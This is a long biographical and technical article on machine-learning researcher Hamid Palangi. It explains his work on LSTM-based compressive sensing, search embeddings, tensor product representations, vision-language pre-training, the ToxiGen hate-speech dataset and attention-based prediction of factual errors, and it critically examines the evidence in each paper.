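# Hamid Palangi: career and research from the University of British Columbia to Microsoft and Google

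## Education in Iran and doctoral research at the University of British Columbia, to 2017

Hamid Palangi is a machine-learning researcher who has worked on web search, systems that connect language with images, the errors of language models, and AI agents. He earned his doctorate in electrical and computer engineering at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver, then worked at Microsoft Research before moving to Google. He wrote nearly all of his papers with other researchers, so the claims in them are not his alone.

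### From Tehran to Vancouver

Palangi studied electronics before moving to machine learning. Iran's universities admit students through a competitive national exam. In a 2020 interview for the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Series to Highlight Young Professionals in Signal Processing*, he recalled that he was "not on the top" of it, which narrowed his choices. His best route to an engineering degree in Tehran was a teacher-training university, whose graduates had to teach electronics in high schools for a set time. He had to study psychology and education alongside engineering, and he liked those two subjects enough to add a second major in teaching English as a foreign language.

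Palangi received a bachelor's degree from Shahid Rajaee University in 2007 and a master's from Sharif University of Technology in 2010, both in electrical engineering, according to the author biographies in *Distributed Compressive Sensing* (Palangi, Ward and Deng, 2015). This time, for Sharif, he had come out at the top of the entrance exam, and the university was by his account the best in the country. His earliest papers listed in *Hamid Palangi*, his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, are one from 2009 on compressing images with a sparse transform and one from 2010 on adaptive filters. He was therefore working on sparsity, which became one of the main subjects of his thesis, before he left Iran.

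After about a year as an engineer at a start-up, Palangi joined UBC in January 2012. Three months into the programme, he went to a workshop in his department where Li Deng of Microsoft Research presented new speech recognition results. Deng's group had used deep learning, in which neural networks of many layers adjust their internal weights to fit examples. Palangi told the IEEE Signal Processing Society that this talk introduced him to the field. Deng had left a professorship at the University of Waterloo for Microsoft in 1999, and in early 2014 he founded the company's Deep Learning Technology Center. By 2013 he and Palangi were publishing together.

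Rabab Ward, a signal-processing researcher at UBC, co-authored their 2013 papers and both main papers of the doctorate. She was president of the IEEE Signal Processing Society in 2016 and 2017, according to UBC's *Rabab Ward* profile. She also supervised Palangi. He has thanked his "advisors" in the plural, but Ward (2025) lists herself as his principal supervisor in her *Curriculum Vitae for Faculty Members* and leaves the co-supervisor column blank.

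Palangi's 2017 thesis, *Deep learning for sequence modelling: applications in natural languages and distributed compressive sensing*, deals with data whose order matters. In text, for example, a word depends on the words before it, and in speech, a slice of sound depends on the sound before it. Palangi applies neural networks that use this order to web search, compressive sensing and speech recognition. For speech, he built a stack of recurrent networks to recognise phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and started each layer from preset values before fine-tuning all the connections. He graduated that May, and UBC's *Convocation May 2017* describes the work as a contribution to "artificial intelligence and human language technologies". He had already interned at Microsoft, and he then took a full-time post at Microsoft Research.

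### Recovering sparse signals

Compressive sensing recovers a signal from fewer measurements than the signal has entries. It works for sparse signals, which can be described by a list of mostly zeros. A pen stroke on white paper is already sparse. Most photographs become roughly sparse after a mathematical transform, such as the cosine transform used in JPEG files.

Call the sparse vector $s$, with $N$ entries of which only a few are non-zero. The sensor multiplies it by a known matrix $A$, which is partly random, and delivers $M$ numbers, with $M$ smaller than $N$:

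$$y = As$$

Each number in $y$ is a weighted sum of the entries of $s$. Recovering $s$ means solving $M$ equations in $N$ unknowns, which infinitely many vectors can satisfy. Sparsity makes the problem solvable. Suppose that $s$ has 144 entries, only ten of them non-zero, and $y$ has 72. If the positions of those ten were known, there would be 72 equations for ten unknowns, and ordinary least squares (choosing the values that minimize the squared error) would recover their values. The hard part is finding the set of non-zero positions, called the *support* of the vector.

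Greedy methods build up the support one entry at a time. A standard rule is to pick the column of $A$ that correlates best with the residual, the part of the measurements that the current estimate leaves unexplained. This rule doesn't use any knowledge of what the signals usually look like, even when thousands of similar signals are available.

Palangi, Ward and Deng replaced the rule with a trained network. They worked on the distributed version of the problem, in which a decoder recovers several sparse vectors, or channels, together. Many earlier methods for this version assumed that the non-zero entries sit at the same positions in every channel. That assumption fails, for example, when cameras point at different scenes. Palangi and colleagues assumed only that the channels depend on one another, and trained the network to learn how.

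The network was a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. An LSTM processes a sequence step by step and carries a memory along. At each step it computes gates, numbers between 0 and 1, from the new input and its own previous output. An input gate controls how much new information enters the memory, and an output gate controls how much of the memory passes into the output. Plain recurrent networks, which have no gates, have trouble learning connections between distant steps because the training signal fades as it travels back through the sequence. In the compressive-sensing work, the sequence runs from one channel to the next rather than over time.

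The recovery procedure goes as follows:

1. Set each channel's residual equal to its measurements, since the decoder has explained nothing yet.
2. Feed a channel's residual to the LSTM, together with the memory from the channel before. The network returns, for every entry of the vector, an estimated probability that this entry is non-zero.
3. Add the most probable entry to the channel's support.
4. Solve a least-squares problem to find the values of all entries now in the support.
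5. Subtract from the measurements what these values account for. The remainder is the new residual. Repeat from step 2 until the residuals are small, or until the procedure has run as many rounds as the vector has entries.

Only the guess in steps 2 and 3 involves learning, and the rest is ordinary linear algebra. Palangi and his coauthors found the whole procedure almost as fast as the greedy methods it builds on. It also requires no extra computation on the sensor. This matters for battery-powered devices, which can send their few measurements to a powerful computer for reconstruction.

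The authors trained the network on signals whose sparse vectors they already knew, using the correct answers at each step of the procedure. They subtracted the largest entry's contribution from the measurements and used the residual as a training input, with the position of the second-largest entry as the correct output. Then they subtracted that entry's contribution too, with the position of the third-largest as the next correct output, and continued until nothing was left.

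The main test used handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small images. The task was to recover four images at once, a 0, a 1, a 2 and a 3, each in its own channel. The researchers cut every image into blocks of 12 by 12 pixels, which gave vectors of 144 entries, and took 72 noisy measurements of each vector. They trained on 200 images and tested on 40 others, ten for each digit. The LSTM method reconstructed the test images with clearly lower error than seven rival methods. All the methods reconstructed the 1 successfully, as its pattern is simple, but accuracy dropped sharply on the 0.

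It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the LSTM itself. Six of the seven competing methods used no training data, and the seventh, which did, came from a 2013 paper by the same three authors. The experiment therefore mainly shows the value of having 200 suitable training examples. The setup also favoured a method that learns, because the first channel always contained a 0 and the second always contained a 1. The LSTM's lead shrank as conditions worsened, and at medium noise levels two of the competing methods came close to its results.

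The authors acknowledged that the method's main limit is its need for training signals similar to those it must recover, and they recommended other methods where such data are scarce or expensive. They also tested it on small photographs of buildings, cows and flowers, and concluded that deep learning helps most when the pattern of non-zero entries is more complicated than those produced by standard image transforms. They called the work a proof of concept.

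### Sentence embeddings for web search

The better-known paper of the doctorate, *Deep Sentence Embedding Using Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (Palangi, Deng and colleagues, 2015), applies almost the same network to words. A search engine that matches queries to pages by shared words will miss pages that express the same idea in different words. One way around this is to use sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meanings of whole sentences, so that sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Palangi and his colleagues trained an LSTM to produce such vectors for queries and web page titles. Six of the eight authors worked at Microsoft Research, including Jianfeng Gao, who would co-author much of Palangi's later work there. Palangi and Gao's first joint paper, an early version of this one, appeared in 2014.

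The network reads a sentence one word at a time. It breaks each word into groups of three letters, so "hotel" becomes "hot", "ote" and "tel", plus pieces that mark its beginning and end. This keeps the input smaller than a list of every possible word. It should also reduce the effect of spelling mistakes, which appeared in about a fifth of the test queries, because a misspelt word keeps some of its groups. The network updates its memory with each word, and its output after the last word is the embedding, a vector of 96 numbers in the main version. One network handles queries and another handles titles. The similarity of a query and a title is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

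Training needs pairs of sentences that mean similar things, and few people will label those by hand in bulk. The authors used clicks instead. When someone types a query and clicks on a result, the click is weak evidence that query and title belong together. They took 200,000 such pairs from the logs of a commercial search engine. For every clicked title they drew a few others at random, usually four, to serve as wrong answers. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is low when the query is much more similar to the clicked title than to any of the others:

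$$\ell = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-\gamma\,[R(Q,\,D^{+}) - R(Q,\,D_j^{-})]}\Big)$$

Here $R$ is the cosine similarity, $Q$ the query, $D^{+}$ the clicked title, $D_j^{-}$ one of the $n$ random titles, and $\gamma$ a constant that enlarges the differences between cosines, since these can't exceed 2. If the clicked title and four random ones all score the same, the loss is log 5, or about 1.6. As the clicked title's score rises above the others, each exponential shrinks and the loss falls towards zero.

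The paper's running example pairs the query "hotels in shanghai" with a page titled "shanghai hotels accommodation hotel in shanghai discount and reservation". Human assessors had rated this match "Good", the second-best of four grades. The LSTM gave the pair a similarity of 0.9161, compared with 0.8165 from a plain recurrent network without gates. For a bad match, between the query "how to fix bath tub wont turn off" and a page about painting a bathtub, the LSTM correctly gave a lower score than the plain network, 0.5944 compared with 0.7016.

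Palangi and colleagues then examined the network to see where the difference came from. For the Shanghai title, most of the input gates were nearly closed at "accommodation", "discount" and "reservation", so these words added little to the memory. They also counted how many of the ten most active memory cells changed markedly at each word. In the query, seven cells responded to "shanghai" and none to "in". They found that some cells specialised by topic, with one reacting to words about food and two others mostly to words about health.

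From this they concluded that the network automatically detects keywords and plays down the other words. Their examples show this general tendency, but the Shanghai title fits it poorly. Under their rule, a word is a keyword if it moves more than four of the ten cells both when the network processes the sentence forwards and when it processes it backwards. In that title, only "discount" qualifies, and it is one of the three words that the input gates had supposedly damped. "Hotel" narrowly fails because it moves eight cells in one direction but only four in the other.

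The ranking test is stronger evidence because it covers far more than a few sentences. The authors sampled queries from a year of search logs and collected the top ten results from several search engines, which trained assessors then graded. They ranked the pages for each query by similarity and scored the rankings with NDCG, a measure that is higher when the most relevant documents come first. NDCG@1 covers only the top result, and NDCG@10 covers the first ten.

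| Model | Parameters | NDCG@1 | NDCG@3 | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | – | 30.5% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| DSSM (ignores word order) | 14.4 million | 31.0% | 34.4% | 41.7% |
| CLSM (convolutional) | 14.4 million | 31.8% | 35.1% | 42.6% |
| CLSM, best larger version | 43.2 million | 32.1% | 35.2% | 42.7% |
| Recurrent network without gates | 14.4 million | 31.7% | 35.0% | 42.3% |
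| LSTM | 14.4 million | 33.1% | 36.5% | 43.6% |

BM25 is a long-established formula that scores pages by the query words they contain. DSSM and CLSM are earlier neural search models that several of the same Microsoft researchers had helped develop. CLSM slides a fixed-width window over the sentence, so it cannot link words that are far apart. The paper reports a statistically significant gain of 1.3 percentage points on NDCG@1 over a CLSM of equal size. The gain over the best larger CLSM, which has three times as many parameters, is 1.0 percentage points.

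The network without gates processed the words in order but scored 31.7%, just below CLSM's 31.8%. The improvement came with the gates and did not require a large model, since an LSTM with two thirds of the parameters reached 32.9%.

Doc2Vec and Skip-Thought, two general-purpose embedding methods of the time, scored 29.1% and 26.9%, both below BM25. The authors took this as a sign that embeddings for search need a training objective made for search. That is plausible, and the Doc2Vec result supports it because they trained Doc2Vec on their own search data. Skip-Thought was trained on about 11,000 books and no search queries, a handicap the authors acknowledge.

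These scores are historical. Search embeddings now come mostly from transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, rather than LSTMs.

The final version of the paper appeared in a journal of the IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery in April 2016. It won a 2018 Best Paper Award from the IEEE Signal Processing Society, which presented the award at a conference in Brighton in 2019. The introduction to the society's 2020 interview with Palangi calls this a "Test of Time" award, but the society's list of awardees does not use that label and includes the paper among six winners under "Best Paper Awards". The society's separate 2018 prize for sustained impact went to Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein for K-SVD, a 2006 algorithm for sparse representation.

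## Language and vision research at Microsoft, 2017 to 2021

Palangi began working full time at Microsoft Research around 2017. In September 2020, the IEEE Signal Processing Society described him as a Senior Researcher at the company's AI lab in Redmond, Washington, and said he had been working on neuro-symbolic representations for three years. Neuro-symbolic research tries to combine neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI. His first neuro-symbolic paper came out in May 2017, the month he graduated.

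His main collaborator in this work was Paul Smolensky, who divides his year between Microsoft's Deep Learning Group and a professorship in cognitive science at Johns Hopkins University. Smolensky studies how a neural network, or a brain, could reason and use grammar. Microsoft's *Paul Smolensky* profile credits him with tensor product representations, the method behind much of Palangi's research in these years.

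Jianfeng Gao, who co-wrote the sentence-embedding paper, worked on web search and machine translation at Microsoft from 2006 to 2014. By January 2020 he headed the Deep Learning Group, and in a podcast that month Microsoft Research presented his newer work on language models and on training with images and text together. Gao and Smolensky are both members of *Neuro-Symbolic Computation for Inference Reasoning*, a project Microsoft set up in December 2016.

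### Tensor product representations

If a network represents a phrase by adding up its word vectors, it gives "house boat", which is a boat, the same representation as "boat house", which is a building. For example, if "house" is (1, 2) and "boat" is (3, 1), the sum is (4, 3) in either order.

Smolensky's method, which he published in 1990, also gives a vector to each position, or *role*. The item that occupies a role is its *filler*. To bind a filler to a role, multiply every number in the one vector by every number in the other, which gives a small table of numbers, a matrix. Then add up the matrices. With (1, 1) for the role "first word" and (1, −1) for "second word", "house boat" becomes

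$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}$$

"Boat house" gives a different matrix, with rows (4, 2) and (3, −1), so the order survives.

The words are now mixed together, but it is possible to get them back. Each role has an *unbinding vector*, whose product with its own role is 1 and with every other role is 0. For "first word" this is (½, ½). Multiplying the matrix by it returns the first word:

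$$\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1/2\\1/2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}=\text{house}$$

The vector (½, −½) returns "boat" in the same way. Recovery is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. If there are too many roles for that, recovery is approximate, although the errors are often small when the vectors have many entries.

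### Question answering with grammatical roles

In *Question-Answering with Grammatically-Interpretable Representations* (2017), Palangi, Smolensky, Xiaodong He and Li Deng built binding into a network that answers questions about a passage of text. Xiaodong He and Li Deng had also worked on the sentence-embedding paper. The team started from BiDAF, an existing question-answering system, and replaced the LSTM layer that reads each word in context. They called the result the Tensor Product Recurrent Network (TPRN).

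TPRN has a fixed number of symbols and a fixed number of roles, which mean nothing before training. For every word, it takes these steps:

1. From the word and the representation of the previous word, it computes a weight between 0 and 1 for each symbol, and another set of weights for the roles.
2. It blends the symbol vectors according to their weights, and does the same with the role vectors.
3. It binds the blended symbol to the blended role and passes the resulting matrix on as its representation of the word.

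During training, an extra penalty pushes the weights for one symbol and one role towards 1 and the rest towards 0. Palangi and his co-authors hoped that symbols would come to stand for meanings and roles for grammatical functions, although the network received no grammatical labels.

TPRN uses only part of Smolensky's method. It binds one symbol to one role for each word and, unlike the house-boat example, never adds several pairs together. *A Simple Recurrent Unit with Reduced Tensor Product Representations* (2018) cited this single binding as a difference from its own approach. Palangi and his coauthors described their use of Smolensky's method as modest.

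They tested TPRN on SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, where each answer is a piece of text from the article. TPRN's answer was an exact match for 66.6% of the questions in the test set, compared with 67.1% for BiDAF. On the validation set, TPRN scored 63.8% and BiDAF 62.8%. They concluded that a network can be made interpretable without losing accuracy.

To work out what the roles meant, they listed the words in the questions that activated each role. Determiners such as "the", "an" and "its" made up 96% of the words that strongly activated Role 9. Role 10 separated every "area" from every "areas". Role 6 distinguished subjects from objects. It responded strongly to 111 of the 124 occurrences of "he" and all 77 of "they", but to one of the 27 occurrences of "him" and none of the 34 of "them".

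The questions also mention the television series *Doctor Who* many times. The Stanford tagger, a standard program for labelling parts of speech, often confused the series title with phrases such as "the first Doctor Who", which refer to an actor in the part. The tagger made 46 errors in 185 cases, while a reading based on role 7 made seven. The gap is less impressive because the researchers worked out what role 7 meant from these same sentences.

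The evidence is weaker for the larger claim that people can read the network's internal states. Palangi and his coauthors discussed only six of the twenty roles in detail. One of those is role 17. Verbs and adjectives make up 82% of the words the network assigns to it, but the network assigns only 4% of verbs to that role. Someone who sees role 17 can therefore make a good guess at the word's type, but knowing that a word is a verb gives almost no idea of its role.

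The symbols had less consistent meanings. The model assigned "Australia", "Belgium" and "Thailand" to symbol 6, but also "flexibility" and "donors". It assigned "wrong", "God" and "nickname" to symbol 2, and the researchers found no common meaning for that symbol. They interpreted symbol 25 as the relative pronoun "who", as in "the actor who". But by their count, the model assigned only 14 of the 45 relative pronouns to symbol 25. It assigned 26 to the symbol they had interpreted as the name in "Doctor Who".

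The accuracy result also comes from a different network than the one that was interpreted. The network that matched BiDAF had 600 symbols and 100 roles, while the interpreted network had 100 symbols and 20 roles. The scores therefore do not measure how well the interpreted network answers questions.

The paper traces some wrong answers to internal mistakes. When asked what type of television show *Doctor Who* is, the network answered "Time Lord", which is what the character is. It had given "Who" the symbol for a question word, and so answered a "who" question. The project sought explanations of this kind, but the paper reports only four such errors. The researchers also did not test the link directly by changing the symbol and checking whether the answer changed. The matching shows that some parts of the network correspond to grammar, but it does not make the network's decisions readable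 in general.

### Turning word problems into programs

TPRN used only binding, while a related Microsoft project, *Tensor Product Generation Networks for Deep NLP Modeling* (2017), used only unbinding to write captions for images. Chen, Huang and four colleagues, including Palangi, Smolensky and Gao, combined the two in *Mapping Natural-language Problems to Formal-language Solutions Using Structured Neural Representations* (2019).

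Their system, TP-N2F, turns a problem in ordinary language into a short program that solves it. To find a number when 60% of it, minus 20, is 88, for instance, the program adds 20 and 88, divides 60 by 100, and divides the first result by the second to get 180. The system encodes the problem by binding each word to a role and adding the results. Another network then turns this sum into a starting point for the program.

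Each step of the program has an operation and its arguments, such as "add", 20 and 88. The network that writes the program treats its internal state as if it had the form

$$H = a_1 \otimes r \otimes p_1 + a_2 \otimes r \otimes p_2$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ stand for the arguments, $r$ for the operation, $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the first and second positions, and $\otimes$ for binding. It unbinds a position first, which leaves an argument bound to the operation, and then unbinds the operation to get the argument. Nothing forces $H$ into this form, so the network has to learn it. Chen and his coauthors showed that if the unbinding steps give the right answers, $H$ must equal such a sum plus a remainder that the unbinding cannot detect.

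On MathQA, a set of about 37,000 word problems, TP-N2F produced exactly the reference program 71.9% of the time, compared with 67.0% for the best LSTM-based baseline. Replacing either half of TP-N2F with an ordinary LSTM lowered the score to between 68% and 69%, which is good evidence that the structure itself helped. The gain in correct final answers was smaller, from 54.0% to 56.0%, but that measure is unreliable because the reference program gave a wrong answer for about 30% of the problems.

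The second test was AlgoLisp, where the system writes small programs in Lisp. TP-N2F passed all the test cases for 84.0% of the problems, compared with 67.5% for an LSTM system. But another system with a separately pre-trained decoder reached 83.8%, so most of that improvement was possible without explicit roles. An earlier workshop version won a best paper award at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society.

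### Vision-language pre-training

In September 2019, a few weeks before the word-problem paper came out, Palangi co-authored *Unified Vision-Language Pre-Training for Image Captioning and VQA* (Zhou, Palangi and colleagues, 2019), on training one network both to describe images and to answer questions about them. The paper did not use symbols or roles. Luowei Zhou, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, did the technical work during a summer internship at Microsoft Research. Gao was the senior Microsoft author.

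Most image-and-text models of the time either handled only tasks such as answering questions or needed separate networks to process the image and write the text. Zhou and colleagues used a single transformer, which processes words and image regions together and lets each draw on information from the others. They first trained it on about three million captioned images from the web. An object detector picked out 100 regions in each image, and the network learned to predict hidden words in the caption.

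The network learned to fill in missing words in two ways. In the two-sided version, it could use the words on both sides of the gap. In the left-to-right version, it could use only the words before the gap, as it must when it writes a caption. Both versions used the same connections and differed only in a mask that blocked some of the words. The network then trained further on each task. To answer questions, it chose from the 3,129 most frequent answers.

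The table gives accuracy on VQA 2.0, a set of questions about images, and CIDEr scores on COCO and Flickr30k, two sets of captioned photographs. CIDEr measures how closely a caption resembles the captions people wrote for the same image.

| Training on captioned web images | COCO (CIDEr) | Flickr30k (CIDEr) | VQA 2.0 (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 114.3 | 56.8 | 70.0% |
| Left-to-right only | 117.7 | 68.5 | 70.2% |
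| Two-sided only | 116.5 | 63.3 | 71.3% |
| Both | 116.9 | 67.4 | 70.7% |

The extra training helped most on Flickr30k, which has only about 30,000 training images. On VQA 2.0 the combined version gained less than a point. It also scored slightly below the left-to-right version on captions and below the two-sided version on questions. The paper acknowledged this trade-off and recommended separate models to anyone who had the resources for them, though with the combined version a developer needs only one model.

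Zhou and colleagues reported the best results among published systems on most measures across the three datasets. On VQA 2.0, LXMERT, a system not yet formally published, scored higher, at 72.5%.

One of the paper's examples shows a weakness of the caption scores. For a photo of people with umbrellas, the network generated a caption with the people standing "in the rain", but one of the five people who described the same photo wrote "in the sun". The network's caption still earned a CIDEr score of 159.8, well above the average, because most of its wording matched the human captions.

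### Explicit structure since large transformers

In his 2020 interview with the IEEE Signal Processing Society, Palangi explained what he wanted from the neuro-symbolic work. He said that developers need to understand the "internal mechanisms inside the current huge black-box models" so that they can explain how a model reached each decision and, where possible, fix it. He called his efforts "early steps" toward this. He also had practical uses in mind, such as describing images for people with impaired vision and finding an answer without reading hundreds of documents.

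He co-authored papers on structured networks until 2022, according to dblp, but by then he was moving towards research on toxicity and factual errors in language models. The field had moved as well, and its leading systems are large transformers with no built-in tensor products.

Researchers disagree about what the success of these systems means for the older idea. Smolensky, McCoy and colleagues, including Gao (2022), argued that AI's progress came partly from more data and computing power and partly from a new kind of computation that combines neural networks with structure. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, stressed how much ordinary networks can do without explicit symbols. Large language models routinely combine familiar ideas in new ways, which many researchers had thought required symbols. However, a misspelling or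 a change of capital letters can still alter a model's behaviour in ways that a strict system of rules would not allow.

Researchers have also used tensor product representations to analyse networks that other people built. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), including Smolensky, studied seven large language models. They fitted a tensor product formula to a model's internal vectors, replaced those vectors with the formula's output, and checked whether the model still gave the right answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and language, average accuracy never fell by more than 2.4 percentage points.

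The team also tested whether editing the model's internal vectors changed its output, which the 2017 paper had not done. In a sentence about economists who stopped some polite tourists, they subtracted the part of the vectors that represented "polite" in its old role and added "polite" in a new one. The model then behaved as if the economists were the polite ones. Across 31 types of edit, the output changed as intended about 90% of the time. This is much stronger evidence than a match between roles and parts of speech, because it shows that the model uses the structure.

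The method still depends on people to propose the roles, and the tests used simple sentences and small, well-defined problems. The fit can also be looser. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) tested sentences with a fixed subject-verb-object pattern. Their formula accounted for over 90% of the variation in the vectors of models built to produce embeddings, but for large language models they reported only that the figure was above 60%. They suggested that the vector they examined, at the full stop, may not be meant to summarize a sentence. Engineers can now make some targeted repairs of the kind Palangi hoped for in 2020, but only where someone has already worked out the structure of the task.

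## Toxicity, factual errors and model evaluation at Microsoft, from 2022

From 2022 on, most of Palangi's papers are about what models get wrong. His 2022 and 2023 papers listed on dblp include tests of video models on distorted input, methods for reducing gender bias in language models, and a benchmark for how well image generators handle spatial relationships between objects.

Ece Kamar and Besmira Nushi, both researchers at Microsoft Research, worked with Palangi on much of this research, and by October 2024 each had written five papers with him. Both worked on the image benchmark and on *Attention Satisfies*, a study of factual errors. Kamar's other three papers with him were *ToxiGen*, the much-disputed *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* and a study of hallucination. Nushi's other three covered false associations in models that handle images and text, getting better reasoning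 from language models, and evaluating large models in general. Kamar is listed last on *ToxiGen* and the hallucination study, and Nushi is listed last on *Attention Satisfies*, a position that usually goes to a project's senior researcher in this field.

### ToxiGen

A toxicity classifier is a program that estimates how likely a text is to be hateful or abusive. Online platforms use classifiers to moderate posts, and AI developers use them to filter what language models write. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) tried to correct two common errors. Classifiers flag harmless sentences that mention a minority, and they miss implicit toxicity, meaning hateful sentences that contain no slurs or swear words.

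Much of this comes from the training data. Researchers usually collect posts from social media, often by searching for offensive keywords, and much of what people post there about minorities is abuse. In one collection, which two of the researchers behind *ToxiGen* had helped to build, more than 93% of the mentions of Jewish people were toxic. A classifier trained on such data can score well by treating a group's name as a sign of hate. If developers then use it to remove toxicity from a language model, the model may stop writing about minorities altogether.

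Hartvigsen and colleagues wanted a dataset in which the name of a group gives nothing away, because each group appears equally often in toxic and harmless statements. Implicit hate is hard to find in bulk, so they had GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, write the statements:

1. For each group, they gathered harmless sentences from news articles and blogs, and implicitly hateful ones from hate forums and Reddit.
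2. They showed some of these to GPT-3, read through its replies and added the best ones to the collection.
3. For every new statement, they drew five sentences at random from one collection and set them out as a list. GPT-3 continued the list with a sixth sentence of the same kind.

One of the harmless examples was "indigenous people have lived in north america for more than 12,000 years".

The finished dataset has 274,186 statements, about 21,000 for each of 13 groups: Black, Asian, Native American, Latino, Jewish, Muslim, Chinese, Mexican, Middle Eastern and LGBTQ+ people, women, and people with mental or physical disabilities. Half of the statements come from toxic prompts. Only 1.8% contain profanity or slurs. The largest earlier dataset in the paper's comparison had 80,000 posts, about three quarters of them explicit.

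About 5% of the statements come from a second method, ALICE, which uses an existing classifier to steer GPT-3, as it writes, towards wordings that the classifier is likely to misjudge. In a comparison using the same prompts, the classifier HateBERT misclassified 26% of the ALICE sentences and 17% of the ordinary ones. The authors acknowledged that someone could misuse the technique to get hate speech past filters.

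They then had three annotators check each of 792 statements. In 90.5% of cases, at least two of the three thought a human had written the statement. All three agreed about toxicity in 55% of cases, and at least two agreed in 93%.

The labels were less reliable, because *ToxiGen* labels a statement toxic if its prompt was toxic, whatever GPT-3 wrote. When annotators rated another 8,960 statements, they judged only 58% of the ordinary statements from toxic prompts to be toxic, and 67% of the ALICE ones. For harmless prompts, at least 90% of the statements were harmless. About four in ten of the dataset's "toxic" labels are therefore doubtful. *ToxiGen* describes its labels as "slightly noisy, though largely accurate", which is generous. The much higher figure in its abstract, 94.5%, is the share of toxic statements that annotators also considered hate speech, not how often the prompt gave the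 right label.

Human ratings can also be wrong. Annotators judged a message thanking "MGTOW" to be harmless, probably because they did not recognise the name as that of a misogynistic group.

The data improved existing classifiers even though its labels were noisy. The table gives AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. People wrote the texts in the first three test sets.

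| Test set | HateBERT before | HateBERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialBiasFrames | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| ImplicitHateCorpus | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ToxiGen test set | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

*ToxiGen* summarises the gain on human-written text as 7 to 19 points, but that range is for HateBERT alone. RoBERTa gained 5 to 9 points and remained close to chance on DynaHate. Both classifiers improved far more on *ToxiGen*'s own test set, which suggests that they partly learned how GPT-3 writes.

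*Hate Speech Targets Detection in Parler using BERT* (2023) dealt with the noise in one of its tests by using only a small human-rated portion of the data. It dropped every statement with a low toxicity score or disagreement between annotators, which left 1,608. Hartvigsen and colleagues had trained a classifier on the 8,960 human-rated statements and published its scores for the whole dataset, so that users could correct some of the wrong labels.

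Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, used *ToxiGen* for its original purpose, testing filters. They sent messages through AutoMod, the streaming site Twitch's widely used moderation tool, on channels that only the team could see. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 6.8% of the hateful messages from *ToxiGen* and another set of implicit hate. When the team added slurs to messages that had got through, AutoMod removed all of them. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or encourage. *ToxiGen*, released three years earlier, was meant to correct both kinds of error.

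Developers also use *ToxiGen* to test language models. They give a model prompts from the dataset and score its output with a classifier. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) describes a test of this kind that uses a classifier from the *ToxiGen* project. Any blind spots that the classifier picked up from the dataset affect the model's score.

In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) questioned how far such scores generalise. They ran five older chat models on four safety benchmarks, including a cleaned-up *ToxiGen* of 6,541 statements, and then changed the task to summarising the text. When summarising the hateful *ToxiGen* statements, all five models produced more output that the classifier labelled toxic than they had in the original task. Some increase is expected, since a faithful summary of a hateful sentence repeats the hate, but the researchers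 argue that a safe model should avoid this in any task. On either view, a good score on the usual test is a poor guide to how a model will behave as a summarising tool.

They also had GPT-4o rewrite the statements for other settings, such as finance and sport. Only the finance versions significantly reduced how often the hateful statements were judged toxic. This is weaker evidence against *ToxiGen*, because the rewrites of its statements got the lowest quality ratings of the four benchmarks.

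### Predicting factual errors

In 2020 Palangi had called for a better understanding of models' internal mechanisms. *Attention Satisfies* (Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023) examined the internal workings of language models for signs that an answer was about to be wrong. Palangi, Kamar and Nushi were among its eight authors.

They treated a factual question as a set of constraints. Each constraint consists of the words that state it and a test that an answer either passes or fails. If someone asks for a word that starts with "e" and ends with "t", "elephant" passes both tests. "Eagle" passes only the first, so it is a factual error. Checking each constraint separately shows which part of the question led to the error.

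They found the sign in the model's attention. When a transformer produces a word, it draws on the words before it, and numbers called attention weights set how much each of them contributes. Earlier studies suggested that attention carries a fact from the words that name the subject to the point where the answer begins, but they mostly examined correct answers. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also examined wrong answers and found that the model's attention to the constraint words was usually weaker in those cases.

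They turned this into a predictor called SAT Probe:

$$P(\text{constraint } k \text{ is met}) = \sigma(w \cdot A_k + b)$$

Here $A_k$ lists the attention weights on the constraint's words in every part of the network, $w$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to questions with known answers, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. For a question with several constraints, the probe multiplies the probabilities, so 0.9 for one constraint and 0.5 for another give 0.45 for the whole answer.

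The team tested the probe on the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, using ten datasets with more than 40,000 questions in total. Seven datasets had one constraint per question, such as the year a basketball player was born or the director of a film. The other three had two, such as winning a Nobel Prize and being born in a given city. Nearly four fifths of the questions were about basketball players, football teams or films, so the range is narrower than the total suggests.

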